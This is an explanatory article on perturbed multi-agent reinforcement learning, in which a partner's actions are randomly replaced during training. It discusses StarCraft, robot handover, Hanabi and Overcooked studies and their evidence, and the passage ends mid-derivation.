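# Perturbing one agent's actions in multi-agent training to build tolerance of unexpected partner behaviour

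## Why agents trained together fail when a partner deviates, and how perturbed training works

Agents that learn together come to depend on each other's exact behaviour. Perturbed multi-agent training teaches them to cope when another agent does something unexpected. The method comes from reinforcement learning, in which an agent improves by trial and error at collecting a numerical reward. While a team of agents practises a shared task, the training program now and then replaces one agent's chosen action with a random or harmful one. The other agents then have to earn what reward they can from the resulting situation.

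### Cooperative tasks and self-play

*Addressing Exogenous Variability in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Byeon and colleagues, 2026) defines a cooperative task in the standard way. At each time step $t$, the environment is in some state $S_t$. Each agent $i$ receives its own partial observation of that state and picks an action $a_t^i$. These actions form a joint action $A_t$. The state and joint action determine the probability $P(S_{t+1}\mid S_t,A_t)$ of each possible next state and a single reward $R(S_t,A_t)$ shared by the whole team. An agent's policy gives the probability of each available action, based on everything the agent has observed and done so far. Training searches for policies that maximise the expected sum of rewards, with later rewards counting slightly less than earlier ones.

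The simplest way to run that search is self-play, in which the same agents, often copies of one network, train together and are tested together. The learner is the agent under study, and a partner is any other agent acting in the same task. In the learner's data, the partner is just another part of the environment, and a very regular one. A deviation is any partner action that differs from what the partner's trained policy would have chosen. Deviations become rare in plain self-play as the policies settle, so the learner gets little practice responding to them, and its response is more or less arbitrary.

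### One corrupted teammate

*On the Robustness of Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lin, Dzeparoska and colleagues, 2020) is an early demonstration of how badly a team can fail when one partner deviates, though it is now mostly of historical interest. In the strategy game StarCraft II, a team of five units fought a computer-controlled team of the same make-up. The five had trained together with QMIX, a 2018 algorithm that combines each agent's estimate of the value of its own actions into one estimate for the team. Lin and colleagues took control of one unit, left the other four on their trained policies, and played 500 games for each way of choosing the corrupted unit's actions.

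The team won 99.8% of its games when nothing was altered. It won 3.4% when the corrupted unit picked random available actions, 1.0% when the unit took whichever action its own network rated lowest, and 0% when a learned adversary (a policy trained to choose the actions that lower the team's reward) controlled the unit. Lin and colleagues reduced the win rate from 98.9% to 0% by tampering only with what that unit observed, without controlling its actions directly.

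These numbers suggest over-reliance, but they are confounded by the team being outnumbered. The corrupted unit typically walked off and hid until its team was nearly beaten, leaving the other four to fight five opponents. Four units might lose most such fights however well they adapted to its absence.

Losing one unit is a smaller handicap for a larger team. In *Towards Comprehensive Testing on the Robustness of Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2022) trained one "traitor" against its own team, both on the same five-unit map and in a battle of eleven marines against eleven. In the marine battle, QMIX's win rate fell from 100% to 6.25%, and the win rate of MAPPO, an algorithm from a different family, fell from 100% to 0%. Being one marine short doesn't seem enough to explain drops this large, because the standard benchmark includes a map where a trained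 team of ten marines is meant to beat eleven. However, Guo and colleagues played only 32 games per condition, and their traitor had learned to do as much damage as possible.

The clearest evidence comes from a task in which the partner still does its job. In *When Will You Hand It Over?*, Khoshnazar, Degany and colleagues (2026) used self-play in a physics simulation to train a humanoid robot to receive a parcel from a giver whose behaviour was also learned. In two separate training runs, the robot completed 95% and 87% of handovers with the partner it had trained with. When that partner still brought the parcel but started one second late, with no other change, success fell to 6% and 33.5%.

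The receiver failed because the two agents had settled into a timing convention. They shared a reward, so any delay reduced the giver's reward too. The giver therefore always started at once, and the receiver learned to grab at one particular moment. With the late partner, the robot's hand was already 42% closed when it first touched the parcel, and it formed a stable grasp in 13% of episodes instead of 99%. Training against a pool of up to eight earlier versions of the giver had not prevented this, because they all kept the same timing.

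The same experiment shows that cross-play, a popular test, can miss agents' sensitivity to a partner's timing. Cross-play pairs agents from separate training runs, usually to test zero-shot coordination, which means cooperating with a partner they never met in training, without further learning. Khoshnazar and colleagues paired each receiver with the giver from the other run and got scores of 96% and 79.5%. Both runs had happened to settle on nearly the same timing, so the agents could score well in cross-play and still fail almost completely under a one-second delay.

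### The training procedure

As a defence, Lin and colleagues suggested treating every agent as a potential adversary during training, so that teammates learn to react to bad actions. Perturbed training does something similar with little computation. One step goes as follows.

1. Each agent observes its surroundings and draws an action from its current policy.
2. With probability $\varepsilon$, the perturbation rate, the training program throws away the partner's action and draws a replacement from some other distribution $q$. Otherwise the partner's action stands.
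3. The environment carries out the joint action and returns a new state and the shared reward.
4. The program records what the learner observed, did and received, whether or not a replacement occurred.
5. From a batch of such records, an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm updates the learner.

Adversarial data injection is one name for this practice of deliberately including steps in the training data where one agent's action was replaced by a random or harmful one. Despite its name, it is used here as a defence. The learner usually gets no signal showing which steps were altered and must cope using only its observations. The partner can keep learning or stay frozen.

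The handover study used a close variant to repair the failure. At the start of each episode, the program draws a hidden delay between zero and one second and holds the giver's hand still until the delay has passed. After 300 further updates, the receiver completed 93.5% and 89% of handovers when its partner was one second late. A control with the same extra training but no delays reached 28% and 33.5%, so the improvement came from the delays. Freezing the giver gave similar results (95% and 90.5%).

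Training draws one delay per episode because perturbing each step independently makes the partner jittery but almost never late. The simulation makes 30 control decisions per second, so a one-second delay would require thirty replacements in a row, all of them "stay still". Even at $\varepsilon=0.5$, the chance of thirty consecutive replacements is about one in a billion, and the chance that every one is "stay still" is smaller again.

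### Ordinary learning in an altered environment

Write $\pi(b\mid s)$ for the probability that the partner's own policy picks action $b$ in state $s$. After the random replacement, the partner's behaviour follows a mixture:

$$\tilde\pi(b\mid s)=(1-\varepsilon)\,\pi(b\mid s)+\varepsilon\,q(b\mid s).$$

Now look at the task from the learner's side. The learner takes action $a$, the partner does something, and a new state $s'$ follows. Averaging over what the partner might do gives

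$$\tilde P(s'\mid s,a)=\sum_b \tilde\pi(b\mid s)\,P(s'\mid s,a,b)=(1-\varepsilon)\,P^{\pi}(s'\mid s,a)+\varepsilon\,P^{q}(s'\mid s,a),$$

where $P^{\pi}$ describes the world with the normal partner in it and $P^{q}$ the world with a partner that always acts from $q$. The expected reward mixes in the same proportions. So as long as the partner's policy stays fixed, the learner faces an ordinary single-agent problem in a slightly different environment, and any standard algorithm applies without modification. (If the partner is learning too, the environment drifts, as it does in all multi-agent training.) *Rationality Measurement and Theory for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2026) uses the same construction for a single agent whose own actions slip, building the training environment as a blend of the original transitions and the average over all actions.

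If training succeeds, the learner finds a best response to the mixture, which is weaker than robustness in the usual technical sense. *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control* (Tessler, Efroni and Mannor, 2019) uses an almost identical formula, $(1-\alpha)\pi+\alpha\bar\pi$, to mix policies for a single agent that sometimes loses control of its actions. But there the replacement policy $\bar\pi$ is the one that does the most damage, and the agent maximises its reward under that worst choice. Random replacement involves no search for the worst choice, so a disastrous deviation counts only in proportion to how often $q$ produces it.

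### When a replacement changes nothing

Step 2 leaves open whether the replacement may coincide with the action it replaces. If the program draws uniformly from all $n$ available actions, it will draw the partner's original action one time in $n$, and that replacement has no effect. The true rate of deviation is then

$$p=\varepsilon\left(1-\frac1n\right).$$

With six actions, a deterministic partner and $\varepsilon=0.5$, a uniform draw over all six actions changes the partner's action 41.7% of the time. If the program draws from the other five actions, the partner's action changes 50% of the time. The draw over all six would need $\varepsilon=0.6$ to reach 50%.

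The gap between the stated perturbation rate and how often actions actually change widens when few actions are legal. *MAGIC* (2026) replaces each chosen action, with some fixed probability, with one drawn uniformly from the actions valid at that moment. When only two are valid, half of those replacements, on average, leave the action unchanged. Agents in two studies that both report "$\varepsilon=0.5$" may therefore have trained with noticeably different partners.

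### A worked example: tight and loose

Suppose the learner can respond to its partner in two ways. A tight response fits the partner's normal behaviour exactly and earns a reward of 10 if the partner behaves normally, but 0 if it deviates. A loose response leaves room for deviations and earns 8 if the partner behaves normally and 6 if it deviates. If the partner deviates with probability $p$, the expected rewards are $10(1-p)$ for the tight response and $8-2p$ for the loose one.

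| Chance that the partner slips | Tight | Loose |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | 8 |
| 10% | 9 | 7.8 |
| 25% | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| 50% | 5 | 7 |
| 100% | 0 | 6 |

Tight and loose perform equally well at a slip rate of 25%. If the slip rate in training is lower, tight is better, so the learner chooses it and ends up no more tolerant than plain self-play would have made it. At higher rates, the learner switches to loose. When replacement actions are drawn uniformly from six actions and every changed action counts as a slip, a 25% slip rate corresponds to $\varepsilon=0.3$.

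The example also shows two quantities needed to judge any experiment of this kind. The nominal reward is what the team earns when every partner follows its trained policy, here 10 for tight and 8 for loose. The reward loss is the nominal reward given up by training for robustness instead of for normal partners only, here 2 points. Whether robustness is worth that loss depends on the partners the learner will meet. Loose earns 1.6 points less than tight on average if they slip 5% of the time (7.9 against 9.5), but 2 points more if they slip half the time.

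If the tolerant response scores $c$ points less than the tight one with a normal partner and $g$ points more when the partner slips, it has the higher average score once the slip rate exceeds $c/(c+g)$. In the example, that threshold is $2/(2+6)$, or a quarter. If a slip under the tight response lost 100 points, $g$ would be 106 and the threshold would fall to just under 2%.

Fully worst-case training always picks the loose response, however rarely partners slip, because its lowest outcome is 6 and the other response's is 0. The criterion of Tessler and colleagues falls between random slips and the full worst case, because their adversary takes over only with probability $\alpha$. In this example the partner has only one bad action, so their criterion gives the same answer as random slips at rate $\alpha$, and the choice switches at the same 25%.

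The criteria give different results when some deviations do more harm than others. If the payoffs stay the same but only one of the partner's five wrong actions ruins the tight response and the other four are harmless, a uniform draw over all six actions at $\varepsilon=0.5$ picks the ruinous one about 8% of the time. Replacing every action raises this only to 17%, or 20% if the program excludes the original action from the draw. Random replacement therefore never reaches the 25% needed to teach tolerance of that deviation, whatever the perturbation rate. An adversary acting half the time would reach 50%.

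Often the learner can wait to see whether the partner has slipped before it commits to an action, although the argument so far assumes it can't. The handover robot can watch the giver's hand and wait. After training with hidden delays, it still completed 95.5% and 93% of handovers with a prompt partner, against 97.5% and 91.5% for the matched control. Both differences are within the 2.5 points by which repeated evaluations of the same pair varied, so the loss of reward, measured here as success rate, is roughly zero. *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control* (2026) likewise found, across ten independently trained copies of each agent, that training with delayed and inconsistent partners did not reduce performance with competent ones.

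Perturbed training can even increase reward. In simulated robot control, Tessler and colleagues found that agents trained for action robustness did better even without perturbations, which they interpreted as regularisation, a guard against fitting the training conditions too closely. The effect on reward is therefore worth measuring in each task, and the tight and loose example explains when to expect a loss.

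### Trembling hands

The idea of testing a strategy against small mistakes is older than modern reinforcement learning. In a Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. Some equilibria look unreasonable because they depend on what players would do in parts of the game that are never reached, where a foolish plan does not reduce a player's payoff. Selten had defined a "perfect" equilibrium, but the definition still left difficulties in these unreached parts, so *Reexamination of the perfectness concept for equilibrium points in extensive games* (Selten, 1975) proposed a stricter one.

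Perturbed training closely resembles one definition of trembling-hand perfect equilibrium, which Wolitzky (2024) gives among several equivalent ones in *Lecture 2* of an MIT game theory course. The definition uses constrained versions of a game in which every player must give each strategy at least a tiny probability, as though their hands sometimes trembled. An equilibrium of the original game is trembling-hand perfect if it is the limit of a sequence of equilibria of these constrained games as the minimum probabilities shrink to zero.

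Suppose two players each choose A or B and always receive the same payoff, which is 1 if both choose A and 0 otherwise. Both choosing A is an equilibrium. Both choosing B is also an equilibrium, since neither player can improve on 0 by switching alone. But now suppose a player who intends B trembles, playing A by mistake with probability $\delta > 0$. The other player then earns $\delta$ on average from A and still nothing from B, so B is no longer a best response, however small $\delta$ is.

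It matters which trembles occur, though. A game in Wolitzky's lecture adds a third action, C, which is terrible for both players. The payoffs, again the same for the two of them, are as follows:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 1 | 0 | −9 |
| **B** | 0 | 0 | −7 |
| **C** | −9 | −7 | −7 |

Suppose again that both players intend B, and that each trembles to A and to C with equal probability $\delta$. Choosing A now earns $\delta-9\delta=-8\delta$ on average, while choosing B earns $-7\delta$. B is therefore the best response, and the poor equilibrium survives because of C, an action that neither player has any reason to choose. If trembles to A were more than twice as common as trembles to C, A would be the best response again. Uniform replacement, the default in perturbed training, makes the two trembles equally likely. Choosing a uniform $q$ therefore affects what the agents learn,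 even if the experimenter chose it because it seemed neutral.

Selten's concept also differs from the training method in that its trembles shrink to zero. As Wolitzky notes, trembles in the limit matter only where a player's best response ties with an alternative, so an equilibrium in which every player would strictly lose by switching always survives. The tight response is strictly better against a partner that acts as expected, so vanishing trembles would never remove it. To teach tolerance in that case, the perturbation rate must stay well above zero. Ties are common in games with many steps, and even a minute rate breaks them in theory, though a learner that works from finite samples might see too few examples to learn which action is better.

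### The auction advice

In economics, d'Eon, Newman and Leyton-Brown (2024) recommend letting policies tremble during multi-agent training, which means playing a uniformly random action with a small probability such as 1%. Their paper, *Understanding Iterative Combinatorial Auction Designs via Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, simulates the multi-round auctions in which governments sell radio spectrum, with learned policies as bidders.

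They give two reasons for using trembles. The first is that trembles push agents away from brittle equilibria, which hold only if the agents coordinate perfectly. Real bidders could probably coordinate that well only by colluding illegally. As a precedent, they cite the card game Hanabi, in which self-play agents can score almost perfectly together yet fail to get a single point with agents from other training runs. The second reason is that trembles help to settle ties. A bidder that is certain to be outbid can drop out at once or drive up its rival's price. Its own payoff is the same either way, but the choice affects the auction's length and revenue. If the rival sometimes errs, the two choices may no longer give the bidder the same payoff.

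In their experiments, d'Eon and colleagues applied this to one of their two learning algorithms. Whenever the algorithm sampled an opponent's move, it drew uniformly at random 1% of the time. The final policies did not include these random draws. In a ten-round auction with one opponent, roughly a tenth of the simulated auctions would contain at least one random draw.

By the formula above, a 1% slip rate changes a learner's choice only where the gain from tolerance when the partner slips is at least 99 times the loss from it when the partner acts normally. That is enough to break ties and to remove conventions whose failure is ruinous, but it would leave the tight response in place. So the auction advice makes sense for selecting among equilibria, but it isn't much of a guide to the rate needed for partners who err often.

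### Names for the method

The method has no settled name, and the names in use refer to somewhat different procedures. "Trembles" usually means rare replacements of an action with one chosen uniformly at random, as in the auction work. *MAGIC* uses the term "action slip" and applies the same slip in training and testing, so its results concern performance in a noisy environment more than tolerance of something new. *The Price of Paranoia* (2026) uses "partner noise" to mean adding random numbers to the probabilities in the other player's strategy, without replacing individual actions. "Fault injection", a phrase from hardware and software testing, tends to suggest a component that breaks and stays broken.

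*Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) distinguishes "Random-all", where every agent acts randomly with a small probability, from "Random-single", where one agent does so with a large probability. Five agents at 10% each produce the same average number of randomly chosen actions per step as one agent at 50%, but in the second case all the randomness comes from one teammate the others can't rely on.

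"Off-policy" is another term with two meanings. In reinforcement learning it normally describes an algorithm that can improve a policy using actions that some other policy chose. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (Schott, Delas and colleagues, 2024) uses it this way when sorting algorithms by whether they train on- or off-policy. An off-policy state is one that the agents' trained policies would almost never reach together, such as a parcel still at rest when the receiver's hand has already begun to close. The two senses are independent. The handover robot learned with PPO, an on-policy algorithm, but the hidden delays still put it into off-policy states.

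## Random partner actions in the card game Hanabi

Much of the research on zero-shot coordination uses Hanabi, a card game that d'Eon and colleagues cite as a warning about brittle teams. Two to five players work together to build five stacks of cards, one per colour, each running from 1 to 5. Players see each other's cards but not their own. On each turn, a player gives a hint, discards a card or plays one. A hint identifies every card of one colour or rank in a partner's hand. Each hint uses one of a limited supply of tokens, and discarding a card restores one. If a played card comes next on its stack, the team scores a point. Otherwise, it loses one of its three lives.

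The maximum score is 25, although some shuffles make this impossible to reach. *Simplified Action Decoder for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Hu and Foerster, 2019) uses a version in which a team that loses its third life scores zero. The two-player game has 20 possible actions (*Expected Return Symmetries*, 2025), though some are illegal at any given moment.

### Private conventions

Hints are scarce and players watch each other's moves, so strong teams use moves to convey more than they literally reveal. Self-play agents develop their own codes for this. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) describes an agent that hinted a particular colour to mean "discard your first card", while an agent from another training run took the same hint to mean "play your second card". The five colours are interchangeable under the rules, so chance events early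 in training determine what each one comes to mean. Self-play agents in the study averaged 23.97 points with their training partners and 2.52 with agents from other runs.

Hu and colleagues' remedy, other-play, shuffles the colour labels separately for each agent in every training game, so that no convention can depend on a particular colour. They illustrate the idea with a game in which two strangers each pull one of ten levers and score only if they pick the same one. Nine levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9. Agents trained by self-play settle on one of the nine, so two strangers trained this way will rarely match. Agents trained by other-play settle on the tenth, because it is the only lever a stranger can single out. In Hanabi, other-play raised the cross-play score from 2.52 to 15.32 and left the self-play score almost unchanged at 23.93.

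In *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity*, Yu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) tried replacing a partner's actions at random. Unlike other-play, this method doesn't require the designer to know the game's symmetries in advance.

### Measuring how alike two partners are

Yu and colleagues started from a guess that an agent should do well with a stranger who acts much like its training partner. To check this, they defined a similarity measure. Let $\pi$ be the learner, $\pi_p$ its training partner and $\pi_o$ the partner it meets in the test. Then

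$$S_\pi(\pi_o,\pi_p)=\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim(\pi,\pi_o)}\big[\mathbf 1\{\pi_o(\tau)=\pi_p(\tau)\}\big],$$

where $\tau$ is everything the partner has seen and done up to some point in a game between the learner and the test partner. In words, the measure is the probability that the training partner would have made the same move as the test partner. Estimating it is easy: play some games with the test partner, work out what the training partner would have done at each of its turns, and count the matches.

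They trained ten agents with each of three algorithms. In independent Q-learning (IQL), each agent estimates the value of its own actions and treats its partner as part of the environment. Value decomposition networks (VDN) add the agents' estimates into one team estimate. The Simplified Action Decoder (SAD), which Hu and Foerster designed for Hanabi, also shows each agent during training which move its partner intended. In all three, one network played both seats, so each agent trained with a copy of itself. Pairing the 30 agents in every way gave 900 combinations, each of which played 10,000 games. Score rose almost linearly with similarity, with Pearson correlations from 0.874 for IQL to 0.905 for SAD (1 would be a perfect line).

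The correlation is strong but less informative than it looks. The 900 pairs are all the combinations of 30 agents with 30 agents, so they include each agent paired with itself. Those self-pairings have a similarity of exactly 1 and close to the top score, which probably raises the coefficients somewhat. The direction of cause is also unclear, because similarity is measured on the games that the mismatched pair played. If an early misunderstanding leads the pair into positions that neither agent has practised, they may well choose different actions there, and low similarity would then be partly a result of bad coordination.

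Even if similarity does cause good scores, perturbing the partner may not help. Yu and colleagues point out that a designer can't make unknown partners more similar to the training partner, so they aim for a higher score at any given level of similarity. Plotting the perturbed agents' scores against similarity would test this directly, but they plot only the unperturbed agents. Perturbation might have raised scores at a given level of similarity, or it might have made separately trained agents more alike.

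### Similarity-Based Robust Training

Similarity-Based Robust Training has two phases. The agents first train in ordinary self-play for 400 epochs, until learning has nearly levelled off. For another 100 epochs, the program replaces 20% of the partner's actions. The replacement always differs from the original action, so the partner deviates 20% of the time and its similarity to the original partner is 0.8 by construction, whatever positions come up.

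If the partner takes 30 turns in a game, about six of its actions will be replaced. If the replacements are random, one or two will be blind plays, since roughly a quarter of the possible actions are plays. Most blind plays lose the team a life. The learner therefore regularly practises in games where the team has lost a life for no good reason or the partner has given a meaningless hint.

Yu and colleagues compared three rules for choosing the replacement:

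- The worst action, meaning the one that the agent's own value estimates rank lowest. This follows the logic of adversarial training.
- The second-best action. Real partners are usually competent, so a good alternative might resemble them more closely.
- A random legal action, which exposes the learner to the widest range of partner behaviour.

The paper reports that random replacement worked best and uses it in all the main experiments, but it gives no numbers for any of the three rules. Readers therefore can't tell whether the advantage of random replacement was large or smaller than the variation between training runs.

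The ranking is still plausible. The lowest-rated action in Hanabi presumably often plays a card that can't score. If the partner takes it on 20% of its turns, the third such action comes after 15 partner turns on average, and the game ends with zero points however well the learner has played, so the learner gains very little from training on such games.

The trouble with second-best actions is subtler and has to do with how players read each other. Hu and Foerster work out what random moves do to a player's beliefs. Let $B(\tau)$ be the learner's belief in a possible history $\tau$ of the game before its partner moves, $u^*(\tau)$ the move the partner would intend given that history, and $|U|$ the number of actions. If the partner picks uniformly at random with probability $\varepsilon$, then after seeing the move $u$ the learner should believe

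$$P(\tau\mid u)\;\propto\;\Big((1-\varepsilon)\,\mathbf 1\{u=u^*(\tau)\}+\frac{\varepsilon}{|U|}\Big)\,B(\tau).$$

The second term leaves some probability on histories in which the partner would never have chosen $u$ on purpose. Hu and Foerster call this blurring. When $\varepsilon=1$, the move carries no information.

Suppose a hint of "blue" means "play your leftmost card", and the partner intends this hint exactly when that card is playable, which is 10% of the time. If the partner is reliable, the learner can be certain the card is playable after a blue hint. If the program replaces 20% of the partner's moves with one of the other 19 actions at random, a blue hint arises by accident in only about 1% of the cases where the card isn't playable, and the learner can still be 89% sure. But if the replacement is always the second-best move, and blue happens to be second-best whenever the card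 isn't playable, the learner can be only 31% sure. This case is extreme, but it shows how conventions could stay mostly informative under random replacement and become much less so under plausible mistakes.

Too much randomness wrecks them as well. In *Evaluating the Rainbow DQN Agent in Hanabi with Unseen Partners* (2020), a learner whose training partner always moved at random averaged 0.00 points across seven test partners. (Partners that are random half the time come up in the next section.)

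### What the perturbed agents scored

For each algorithm, Yu and colleagues trained ten plain agents, ten with other-play and ten with perturbation, all for 500 epochs. They ran cross-play in two ways. Within an algorithm, agents played with others trained by the same method from different random seeds. Across algorithms, they played with plain agents trained by the other two algorithms. These are the mean scores out of 25, with standard errors:

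| Algorithm and test | Plain | Other-play | Perturbed |
|---|---|---|---|
| IQL, within | 13.55 ± 0.99 | 11.93 ± 1.10 | 15.72 ± 0.70 |
| VDN, within | 7.70 ± 0.86 | 6.11 ± 0.81 | 11.38 ± 0.92 |
| SAD, within | 14.12 ± 0.86 | 11.35 ± 0.93 | 14.70 ± 0.77 |
| IQL, across | 12.39 ± 0.21 | 11.35 ± 0.22 | 13.25 ± 0.20 |
| VDN, across | 9.97 ± 0.20 | 8.65 ± 0.22 | 12.14 ± 0.20 |
| SAD, across | 11.32 ± 0.20 | 9.25 ± 0.19 | 13.19 ± 0.19 |

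The perturbed agents have the highest mean in every row. This comparison is much better evidence for the method than the correlation is, because the plain agents had the same amount of training. However, only VDN's gain is clear, at 3.68 points, or about 2.9 times the standard error of the difference. IQL's gain of 2.17 points is suggestive, at 1.8 times its standard error. SAD's gain of 0.58 points is half its standard error and could easily be chance.

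The gains across algorithms are 0.86, 2.17 and 1.87 points, each about three times its error or more. They also matter more in practice, because the test partners there had not gone through the same perturbed training. However, the errors may be too small. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026) explain in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* that pairing every trained agent with every other breaks the independence that ordinary standard errors assume. Among ten agents, each is in a fifth of the pairings, so one unlucky training run moves the average a lot. In one of their experiments, three of the eight agents were noticeably weak, and those three would appear in 64% of the pairings if every agent were paired with every other. Yu and colleagues don't explain how they calculated their errors. If they treated pairings as independent, the case for IQL becomes weak, but the larger gains across algorithms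 for VDN and SAD would probably hold.

Yu and colleagues suggest that perturbation works by stopping agents from forming a "special consensus". This is hard to accept because the agents have 400 epochs to form their conventions before the first replacement. The last 100 epochs seem more likely to teach them to rely less on those conventions, or to recover after a misunderstanding. Neither amounts to understanding a new partner's conventions. A partner with a different convention will misuse the blue hint in the same way every time, whereas a random replacement changes only one action. As with the late handovers, independent slips rarely add up to a consistent difference in behaviour.

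SAD is designed to undo this blurring by telling each agent during training what its partner meant to do. If the perturbed SAD agents still received the original action after it was replaced, they could keep trusting every hint and would have had less reason to loosen their conventions. That might explain the small gain within SAD, but it doesn't easily explain the larger gain across algorithms. Yu and colleagues don't specify which action their agents received.

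### Why other-play did so badly

Other-play lowers every score in this table, whereas Hu and colleagues found that it multiplied SAD's cross-play score by six. Part of the difference comes from the baseline, since plain SAD agents scored 2.52 in Hu and colleagues' study and 14.12 in Yu and colleagues' later one. Hu and colleagues mixed four network architectures, while Yu and colleagues varied only the random seed. The agents in the later study therefore probably had more compatible habits, which left less room for other-play to improve their scores.

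That doesn't explain why other-play made things worse. The agents may not have finished learning. There are 120 ways to relabel five colours, and an agent that has to cope with all of them may need more than 500 epochs. Wolski and colleagues tested 22 implementations of other-play in Yokai, a newer cooperative card game, and discarded 11 because the agents played poorly even with their own training partners. Agents from the remaining 11 cooperated about as well with partners from other implementations (4.85 points) as with partners from the same one (4.89). So small coding choices can decide whether agents trained with other-play learn the game. Average self-play scores would reveal such a failure, but Yu and colleagues don't report any, so their table isn't good evidence that perturbation beats a properly trained version of other-play.

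### The unknown reward cost

The missing self-play scores also make it impossible to tell how much perturbation reduces reward. In Hu and Foerster's two-player experiments, unperturbed IQL, VDN and SAD agents scored high with their own partners, averaging between 23.77 and 23.87 points. Perturbed agents might match that, or they might score several points lower because they rely less on hints.

Perturbation could still be worthwhile if it moderately lowered self-play scores. Suppose it lowered VDN's self-play score by one point and raised its score with strangers from the same algorithm by 3.68. By the threshold formula in the previous section, perturbation would improve VDN's average score once strangers made up more than $1/(1+3.68)$, or 21%, of its partners. If the self-play loss were four points, the threshold would be 52%.

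No Hanabi study from 2024 to 2026 seems to have measured how much replacing partner actions during training lowers self-play scores. In the closest measurement, *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs* (Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2025) instead gave all agents a bonus for acting unpredictably during training, then had them always take their most probable action in the test. Raising the bonus fivefold lifted the two-player cross-play score from 15.45 to 24.45, while self-play slipped from 24.51 to 24.48. The drop in self-play was larger with more than two players, at 0.28 points with three, 0.25 with four and 0.77 with five (where the bonus was eight times the baseline), but cross-play gained far more each time.

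These small losses don't carry over to Similarity-Based Robust Training. An agent that earns a bonus for unpredictability can still avoid random moves that would ruin the game, because its training balances the bonus against the expected score, whereas a program that replaces one action in five does so regardless of the expected score. Still, Forkel and colleagues show that agents in two-player Hanabi can become compatible with agents from other training runs with almost no loss in score, and at scores well above any in Yu and colleagues' table.

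Compatibility of that sort has limits, which Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026) measured in *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*. High-entropy agents scored 24.43 with one another but 11.64 with bots trained on human games, no better than the 13.60 of ordinary self-play agents. Agents scored highest with those bots, at 21.75, when their self-play training also rewarded them for matching a program that a language model had written from a description of human players' conventions. These agents scored 24.28 in self-play, about 0.2 points less than the high-entropy agents. Knowing roughly what a partner's hints mean raised scores with the bots by about ten points, several times the largest gain that Yu and colleagues got from random replacement with any partner.

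## Half-random partners in Overcooked and simulated football

A partner that moved at random half the time would ruin most hints in Hanabi, but cooking games such as Overcooked are more forgiving because players can see the whole kitchen and can often do much of the work alone. In *An Efficient End-to-End Training Approach for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination*, Yan, Guo and colleagues (2023) used a method called E3T (Efficient End-to-End Training) to train Overcooked agents with half-random partners. These agents cooperated with unfamiliar partners better than agents trained by methods that need much more computation.

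### The Overcooked kitchens

The task is a simplified version of the video game Overcooked that *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) used to test teamwork with people. Two cooks share a small grid. At each time step, each cook moves in one of four directions, stays still or interacts with whatever is in front of it. To make a soup, the cooks put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps, fetch the soup with a plate and deliver it. Each delivery earns the team 20 points.

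Most studies use the same five kitchens, or layouts. The number of possible states in each comes from Yan and colleagues.

| Layout | What it demands | Possible states |
|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | Sharing a small floor without blocking each other | 5.3 × 10⁷ |
| Asymmetric Advantages | Working in separate halves, where each cook can finish a soup alone | 1.2 × 10¹⁴ |
| Coordination Ring | Moving around a loop one square wide | 6.8 × 10¹⁰ |
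| Forced Coordination | Working in separate halves and passing ingredients across a counter | 2.0 × 10⁹ |
| Counter Circuit | Circling a long counter or passing onions over it | 5.8 × 10¹⁶ |

Counter Circuit has so many states mainly because each of its 16 counter squares can hold an onion, a plate, a soup or nothing. The counters alone allow 4¹⁶, or about four billion, arrangements. Two self-play agents that always circle clockwise and never put anything down see very few of them. In *OvercookedV2*, Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) attribute most failures with new partners in these kitchens to states missing from training.

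### How E3T trains an agent

The usual remedy at the time was population-based training, which trains a pool of partners that behave differently from one another, then trains one learner to cooperate with all of them. The partners can be varied, for instance, by using several random seeds and keeping early, less skilled versions. The strongest such method in Yan and colleagues' comparison, Maximum Entropy Population-based training (MEP), rewards partners for skill and encourages variety by giving the pool a bonus for being unpredictable on average.

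E3T gets the skill and the variety from two separate policies and mixes them. The skilled one is a copy of the learner's current policy, $\pi_e$, and the varied one, $\pi_r$, picks uniformly among all actions:

$$\pi_p=(1-\varepsilon)\,\pi_e+\varepsilon\,\pi_r.$$

This is the mixture from the first section with a uniform $q$ over all six actions, so $\varepsilon=0.5$ changes the partner's action on about 42% of steps.

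The learner also has a separate module that predicts the partner's next action. It needs this prediction because both cooks move at once, so it can't see what the partner does before choosing its own action.

1. An encoder network reads the partner's last five actions and the states in which it took them. A second network combines the result with the current state and outputs a probability for each of the partner's six possible actions.
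2. The learner draws its action from a policy that takes in both the current state and this prediction.
3. The partner, a copy of the learner, expects a prediction too, but the program gives it a random set of probabilities instead. With probability $\varepsilon$, the program then draws the partner's action uniformly at random.
4. The kitchen moves on one step, and the program records the state, both actions and the reward.
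5. After a batch of steps, the program adjusts the prediction module to give higher probability to the actions the partner really took. It updates the learner's policy with PPO, the same algorithm that trained the handover robot.

Feeding the partner random predictions is a second, milder perturbation, and it affects the partner even when $\varepsilon=0$. Yan and colleagues justify it partly by noting that some people pay no attention to what their AI partner is about to do.

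During training at $\varepsilon=0.5$, even a prediction module that always identified the partner's intended action would be right on only 58% of steps, because random changes alter the action on the other 42%. The module therefore learns to spread its probabilities across actions, and the learner gets used to acting on uncertain predictions.

### The bound on reward cost

Yan and colleagues prove a bound that seems to limit how much reward this training can cost. Let $V(\pi,\pi')$ be the expected sum of rewards when the two cooks follow $\pi$ and $\pi'$, with each later step discounted by a further factor of $\gamma$. Let $\alpha$ be the largest reward available in one step, and let $\pi_e'$ be the best response to the mixture $\pi_p$. Then

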